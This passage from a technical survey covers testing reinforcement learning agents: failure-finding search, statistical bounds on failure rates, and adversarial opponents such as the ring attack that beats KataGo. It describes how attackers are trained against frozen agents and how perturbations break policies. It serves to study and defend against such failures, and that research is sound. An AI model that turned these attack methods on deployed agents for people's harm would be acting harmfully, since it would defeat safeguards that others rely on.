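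Prior Random Testing needed less than half as many tests as random testing on each of the four tasks. The method depends on a good guess about where the agent will fail. For Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues guessed the bottom of the valley, at a position of −0.5, but the failures were closer to −0.3. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with 47 starting variables, the method's advantage over two of the other searches could be due to chance.

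Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of agents trained with eight different algorithms on the three smaller tasks. Within each task, most agents failed in similar, solid blocks of scenarios, and some failures were isolated points elsewhere. Searching by mutation suits the blocks, since a near-miss is likely to have a failure beside it. Near-misses don't help it find the isolated failures, so finding those depends on how widely the tests are spread.

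### Predicting failures before running them

When each episode is expensive, a tester can search in a cheap model first. *DreamTest* trains a neural network on the step-by-step record of the agent's training, so that it learns to predict both the agent's actions and their consequences. Given a new scenario, the network plays out several imagined episodes without using the simulator. Each imagined episode receives the score

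$$s = \sum_t P(\text{episode ends at step } t)\; \hat y_t,$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the network's failure prediction for an episode that ends at step $t$. The average score over the imagined episodes shows which scenarios are most worth running.

The experiments allowed 50 simulator runs per search. With the average of ten such networks and the best search algorithm for each task, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures in a parking agent, 21.5 in a humanoid that has to stay upright and 12.2 in a car that steers by camera. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, respectively. Random testing found fewer than one failure each for parking and driving, and at most four for the humanoid.

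Random testing found oddly few failures in the driving task. The final agent failed on 12.8% of the roads from its training record, a rate that would produce about six failures in 50 runs. The recorded roads are probably harder than the randomly sampled ones, so the driving comparison may overstate the benefit of prediction.

*DreamTest* also warns that a search may just repeat failures the developers already know about. In the driving task, a genetic algorithm that mutated failures from the training record produced 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats of recorded ones. The 3.8 new ones covered 1.1 kinds of behaviour on average. Scoring 3,000 fresh roads and running the 50 with the highest scores found 12.2 new failures of 4.8 kinds, although the genetic algorithm would look three times as good if repeats were counted.

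Training records also go out of date, because the agent keeps improving after an early failure. When the researchers reran about 118 recorded parking failures with the final agent, it succeeded in 71. It also failed in 20 scenarios where it had once succeeded. For the humanoid, 439 recorded failures became successes and 406 successes became failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, but they are another reason to doubt that weak and strong versions of an agent always fail in similar ways.

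### Whether any policy could have succeeded

A failure in an impossible scenario does not show a flaw in the agent. Guided search is more likely than random testing to produce such scenarios, because it favours those where the agent earns lower returns. Pang and colleagues therefore count a failure as a bug only if an ideal policy could have avoided it. They tried to ensure that every scenario was solvable by limiting how the search could mutate it, for example by placing flat ground between the walking robot's obstacles.

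Kang and colleagues checked each failure with a second, independently trained policy and counted it only if that policy succeeded in the same scenario. Such a success is good evidence that the scenario is solvable, but when both policies fail, the scenario may be unsolvable or the policies may share a weakness. On CARLA, the second policy failed in 2.5% of random episodes, so the check may have discarded some genuine bugs.

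Eniser, Lin and colleagues, in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, describe another check, which needs no second policy. They test the agent on pairs of scenarios in which one is a relaxed version of the other, for example with one obstacle fewer, so any solution to the harder scenario also solves the easier one. If the agent succeeds in the harder scenario but fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable. The check can't detect a bug that makes the agent fail in both.

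Chance affects how well each run goes, so Eniser and colleagues run the agent several times on each scenario and report a bug only if it does worse on the easier one every time. The number of runs affects how many false alarms remain. Suppose the agent is equally good at both scenarios, so each comparison between runs is a coin flip. With five runs, it would do worse on the easier scenario every time in 1 case out of 32, so 1,000 such pairs of scenarios would produce about 31 false alarms.

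### How often a found failure would occur

A failure found by search may be common, extremely rare or impossible under the test distribution. Lin and colleagues let the CartPole cart start up to 0.9 units from the centre, moving at up to 0.3 units per second. The standard limit for both is 0.05, and fewer than 1% of their starting states fall within that range. If the agent drops the pole after starting at −0.9, that failure adds nothing to $p$ in the standard task, but it matters if people will use the agent with the cart off-centre.

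Random testing around a known failure can show how much the failures in that region contribute to the overall failure probability $p$. Suppose a tester finds a failure and draws a box around it that holds 1 in 10,000 of the scenarios in the test distribution. The tester then runs 100 scenarios sampled at random from the box, and the agent fails in half of them. The box therefore contributes about 1 in 20,000 to $p$. Failures elsewhere can only add to this, so it is a lower limit on $p$, whereas a test on random seeds that finds no failures gives an upper limit.

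### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failures, only its random scenarios can be used to calculate an upper limit on $p$, because the zero-failure bound requires independent draws from the test distribution. For example, if a fuzzer runs 1,000 random scenarios and 4,000 mutated ones without a failure, the 95% limit is 0.30%, based on the 1,000 random scenarios alone. The mutated scenarios may be reassuring, but there is no standard formula for using them to tighten the limit.

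A search that finds no failures is reassuring only if it would have found one had there been any. Lin and colleagues ran G-Model 20 times on their Mountain Car agent, with up to 100,000 tests per run. In 19 of the 20 runs it found nothing, although random testing had found 56 failures in 100,000 episodes. Wrongly applying the zero-failure bound to one of those 19 runs would suggest that the agent fails in less than 0.003% of episodes, when the true rate was almost 20 times as high. Testers can guard against this by first trying the search on an agent with known failures, such as an earlier checkpoint.

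Even when a search finds fewer failures than before, the agent may not have improved. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on failures that QDFuzz had found, then ran QDFuzz again. The second run found 1,414 failures, down 41.5% from 2,418. But random testing of the same retrained agent found 5,062 failures, up from 4,399.

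## Adversarial opponents and disturbances

An adversary is an opponent or a source of disturbances that testers have optimised to make the agent fail. An opponent in a game acts throughout the episode, unlike a fuzzer. If it has practised against the agent, it can repeat whatever worked, however strange or unlikely.

### Average and worst case

Let $J(\pi, \alpha)$ be the average return of the agent $\pi$ when the opponent follows policy $\alpha$. Random testing draws opponents from some distribution $P_A$, while a worst-case test concerns the lowest return over a permitted set $\mathcal{A}$:

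$$J_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim P_A}[J(\pi, \alpha)], \qquad J_{\text{worst}} = \min_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} J(\pi, \alpha).$$

Suppose an opponent can follow any of 10,000 plans, and the agent always beats 9,999 of them and always loses to the other. With a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average return over random plans is 0.9999. A test on 100 seeds has a 99% chance of showing no losses. But an opponent who knows the winning plan wins every game, so the agent's lowest return is 0.

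Nobody can compute $J_{\text{worst}}$ exactly for a game as large as Go, because that would mean checking every possible opponent. Testers can only search for opponents that the agent plays badly against. Each opponent they try gives an upper limit on the worst-case return. If the agent wins 3% of its games against some opponent $\alpha'$, its worst-case win rate is at most 3%. An attacker that the agent beats 95% of the time gives only a weak limit, because a better attacker might win far more often.

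Game theorists usually measure exploitability, the amount an ideal attacker could gain. An actual attacker may gain less, so its result is a lower bound on exploitability. To tighten this bound, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of systems with many agents, trained three attackers by different methods and used the result of the most successful one.

### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

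Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such attackers with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the agent under test is frozen, its responses are just part of the attacker's environment. When the attacker takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ is

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a),$$

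where $T$ gives the rules of the two-player game. The attack then has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent and build it into the environment.
2. Reward the attacker for winning and penalise it for losing or drawing.
3. Train the attacker with a standard algorithm, here PPO.
4. Freeze the attacker too, and measure its win rate over many new games.

The last step is random testing again, with the opponent held fixed, so the earlier formulas for intervals apply.

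Kang and colleagues say adversarial testing is typically slow and requires access to the agent's internals. This attack needs only the agent's actions, and training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

### Robots that fall over by themselves

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against published agents that controlled simulated robots in two-player games. The agents had learned by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves or their usual opponents. They had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, while each attacker trained for 20 million.

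In "You Shall Not Pass", a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner often fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers also tested a "masked" runner, which always received a typical starting position for the blocker instead of its actual position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
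|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

Hiding the blocker's position from the runner made the runner worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, not by blocking it.

Strange behavior alone was not enough to win at blocking or sumo wrestling, where opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so a tester could have found a weakness there without training an opponent.

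The attack was also less effective in some games. In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One agent fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other agents the adversary did worse than normal opponents. It did worse still when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker with fewer joints to position has less influence over what the agent observes.

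### The attack on KataGo

None of these robots was as good as a human athlete, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network, trained by self-play, with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. They estimated that at 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best human players.

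The attacker also searched ahead, but used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker began with random weights and faced increasingly difficult opponents: first early versions of KataGo without search, then later versions, and finally later versions with more and more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

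The researchers repeated the attack on the version of KataGo with the new rule. The second attacker, trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured them. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, though a human player would have seen the danger much earlier.

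Without the rule against early passes, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits to an attacker that loses to amateurs. KataGo's worst-case win rate is therefore at most about 3.7%, with 95% confidence. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

### Why more self-play games would not have helped

A tester could have run millions more games of KataGo against itself, each on a new seed, without discovering this weakness. In each game one copy wins and the other loses, so the average win rate is 50% whatever the program's faults. The tester would have to notice the fault in the games themselves, but a copy of KataGo also evaluates the ring as safe and is therefore unlikely to attack it.

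A new seed changes which plausible moves KataGo chooses, but it doesn't make KataGo play like the attacker. If an attack takes 30 moves, each of which KataGo would choose 1% of the time in that position, the whole sequence would come up about once in $10^{60}$ games. Many different sequences would work, so the true chance of seeing an attack is higher, but it can still be far too small for random testing to find one.

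Human Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness either.

Unlike testing, further self-play training changes the agent and can make it more robust. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against successive checkpoints of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers gained about 1.0 unit per round against an early checkpoint but about 0.25 against more experienced ones. This suggests Solly became harder to exploit, although a stronger attacker might have gained more. KataGo, however, still had a serious weakness after an enormous amount of self-play.

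### Attempts to repair the weakness

Retraining an agent against a known adversary usually protects it from that adversary. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner, the original adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. But a newly trained adversary then won at least as often as the original had before the retraining, this time by tripping the runner.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

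Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The next table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each defended program.

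| Defended program | Attacker | Visits by the program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
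| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, as the 4% shows, but the nine rounds also show that an attack can fail even when the agent is vulnerable. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained on. The last attacker beat those same versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

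Since the transformer had the same weakness, they suspect that self-play causes it, because a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent has identical habits. They hope that training against a large enough collection of attacks could solve the problem. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game heavily and won the next two, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). By contrast, one of Wang's co-authors used the ring attack to beat a KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start.

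Professionals now discuss such attacks openly. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving them nine handicap stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He gave no win rates on the livestream, so his remark shows that the method has spread but not how well it works on current programs.

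### Disturbed observations and actions

An adversary can also interfere with what the agent observes. The tester then has to limit the size of the interference, usually by allowing each input to change by at most $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{A}_\epsilon = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every input } i\}.$$

In CartPole, $\epsilon = 0.001$ for the pole's angle would represent a slightly inaccurate sensor. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the adversary could make a falling pole look upright, and any agent would fail.

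Small errors do much more harm when an adversary chooses them. Suppose an agent decides between two actions by adding up 7,056 pixels (an 84 × 84 image) with equal weights. Random errors of $\pm\epsilon$ mostly cancel, typically shifting the total by $\epsilon\sqrt{7056} = 84\epsilon$. If every error points in the harmful direction, the shift is $7056\epsilon$, or 84 times as large. Real networks are not this simple, but *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found chosen errors about ten times as effective as random noise. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that agents from three training algorithms were all vulnerable to chosen errors on four Atari games, though to different degrees.

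An agent's actions can also be disturbed. Sticky actions do this at random, whereas the adversary in *When Actions Disappear* (2026) chose which actions to make unavailable to agents trained by self-play. The adversary did 2.2 times as much harm as removing actions at random in a small version of Leduc, a simplified form of poker, and 4.8 times as much in a version with about 100 times as many states.

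Developers often train agents against such disturbances to make them more robust. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trained humanoid robots this way, warns that the attacker may stop improving, and the robot then adapts too closely to a weak attacker. Testing against that same attacker would then make the robot look safer than it is.

### Whether anyone would attack

One argument for testing the worst case before deployment is that someone may deliberately cause it. An agent's average performance against random opponents is then a poor predictor of its performance after deployment, because the attacker chooses the opponent.

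One objection to adversarial testing is that many agents have no adversaries. Nobody gains by making a warehouse robot fall, for example. An attacker may also have no copy of the agent to train against, and an attack trained on one agent can work poorly on others. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against the Go program KataGo, but it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs.

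However, people can learn an attack from examples and adapt it, so the compute-intensive training has to happen only once. The co-author who gave KataGo nine stones had studied the attacker's games and played without a computer's help. The same player also beat Leela Zero, and others have since beaten several more programs the same way.

A deployed agent's failure rate can rise quickly once an attack is public. If a share $a$ of opponents know an attack that works 97% of the time, and the agent never loses to anyone else, it loses $0.97a$ of its games. That is about 0.1% of games if one opponent in 1,000 knows the attack, and 9.7% if one in ten does. The failure rate rises even though the agent hasn't changed, because the distribution of opponents it faces no longer matches the one it was tested on.

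### Whether the same states arise by chance

Without an attacker, an agent might still reach the states that an attack reveals. If this happens only by chance, its probability is already part of $p$, and random testing can put a limit on it. A state that comes up once in $10^{60}$ episodes doesn't matter to a user who faces no attackers. KataGo's weakness seems to have gone unexploited for years, and random blockers failed against the runner, which suggests that some of these states are very rare in ordinary use.

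The argument is stronger when ordinary use includes situations that were rare in training. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested a Go network on a problem from a book for human players. The solution involves a rare pattern in which a player sacrifices some stones to capture others. The network rated one position 0.99 for White, close to the maximum of 1, but this was badly wrong. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data. No attacker was involved, but people who compose Go problems also look for unusual positions, so this is only limited evidence about normal games.

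### Whether the failure exposes a general defect

An attack may also help diagnose an agent's weaknesses. If KataGo can't tell when a large ring is in danger, its understanding of Go has a gap that may cause other errors. The ring attack supports this view, because it works on different programs and on a different kind of network, and new forms of it kept appearing after each repair.

Other attacks seem to expose only a narrow fault. For example, one extra rule stopped the attacker that relied on early passes. A practical way to tell the difference is to repair the fault and then train a new attacker. If the new attacker wins in a similar way, the repair probably fixed examples of the defect rather than its cause. If it has to use a different method, as the blocker did when it began tripping the runner, the repair helped, but the agent may still be easy to beat.

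### Restricting attacks to plausible ones

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that attacks on an agent's states often produce situations that could not really occur. They also argue that such attacks measure robustness to interference, whereas a safety test should check whether the agent meets its requirements. For example, a car under attack may earn less reward merely because it arrives late. Their method, STARLA, searches for episodes that end in an unsafe state, such as a collision.

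Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about an attack that added two chosen moves to a Go board. The game record then implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move. They point out that anyone who could force KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

Researchers usually respond by limiting what the adversary can do. Wang's attacker can only place stones or pass, as any Go player can, and Gleave's can only move its own body under the simulator's physics. These limits don't necessarily make attacks harmless. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) reports that a simulated drone's mission success fell from about 98% to 28–29% even when errors in its position readings were limited to plausible ones.

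Restricting the adversary matters even more when it is supposed to cooperate with the agent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested agents in a game where players collect coins. An unrestricted adversary collected none, which reduced every agent's return to zero, so the test could not distinguish between the agents. The researchers then allowed only "rational" adversaries, whose play would be the best choice with some possible partner. An agent that had scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with one of these adversaries, because it relied on players always moving around each other clockwise.

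A plausible attack can still be very unlikely. Every move in the ring attack is legal, but we can't infer from this how often an ordinary opponent would use the attack.
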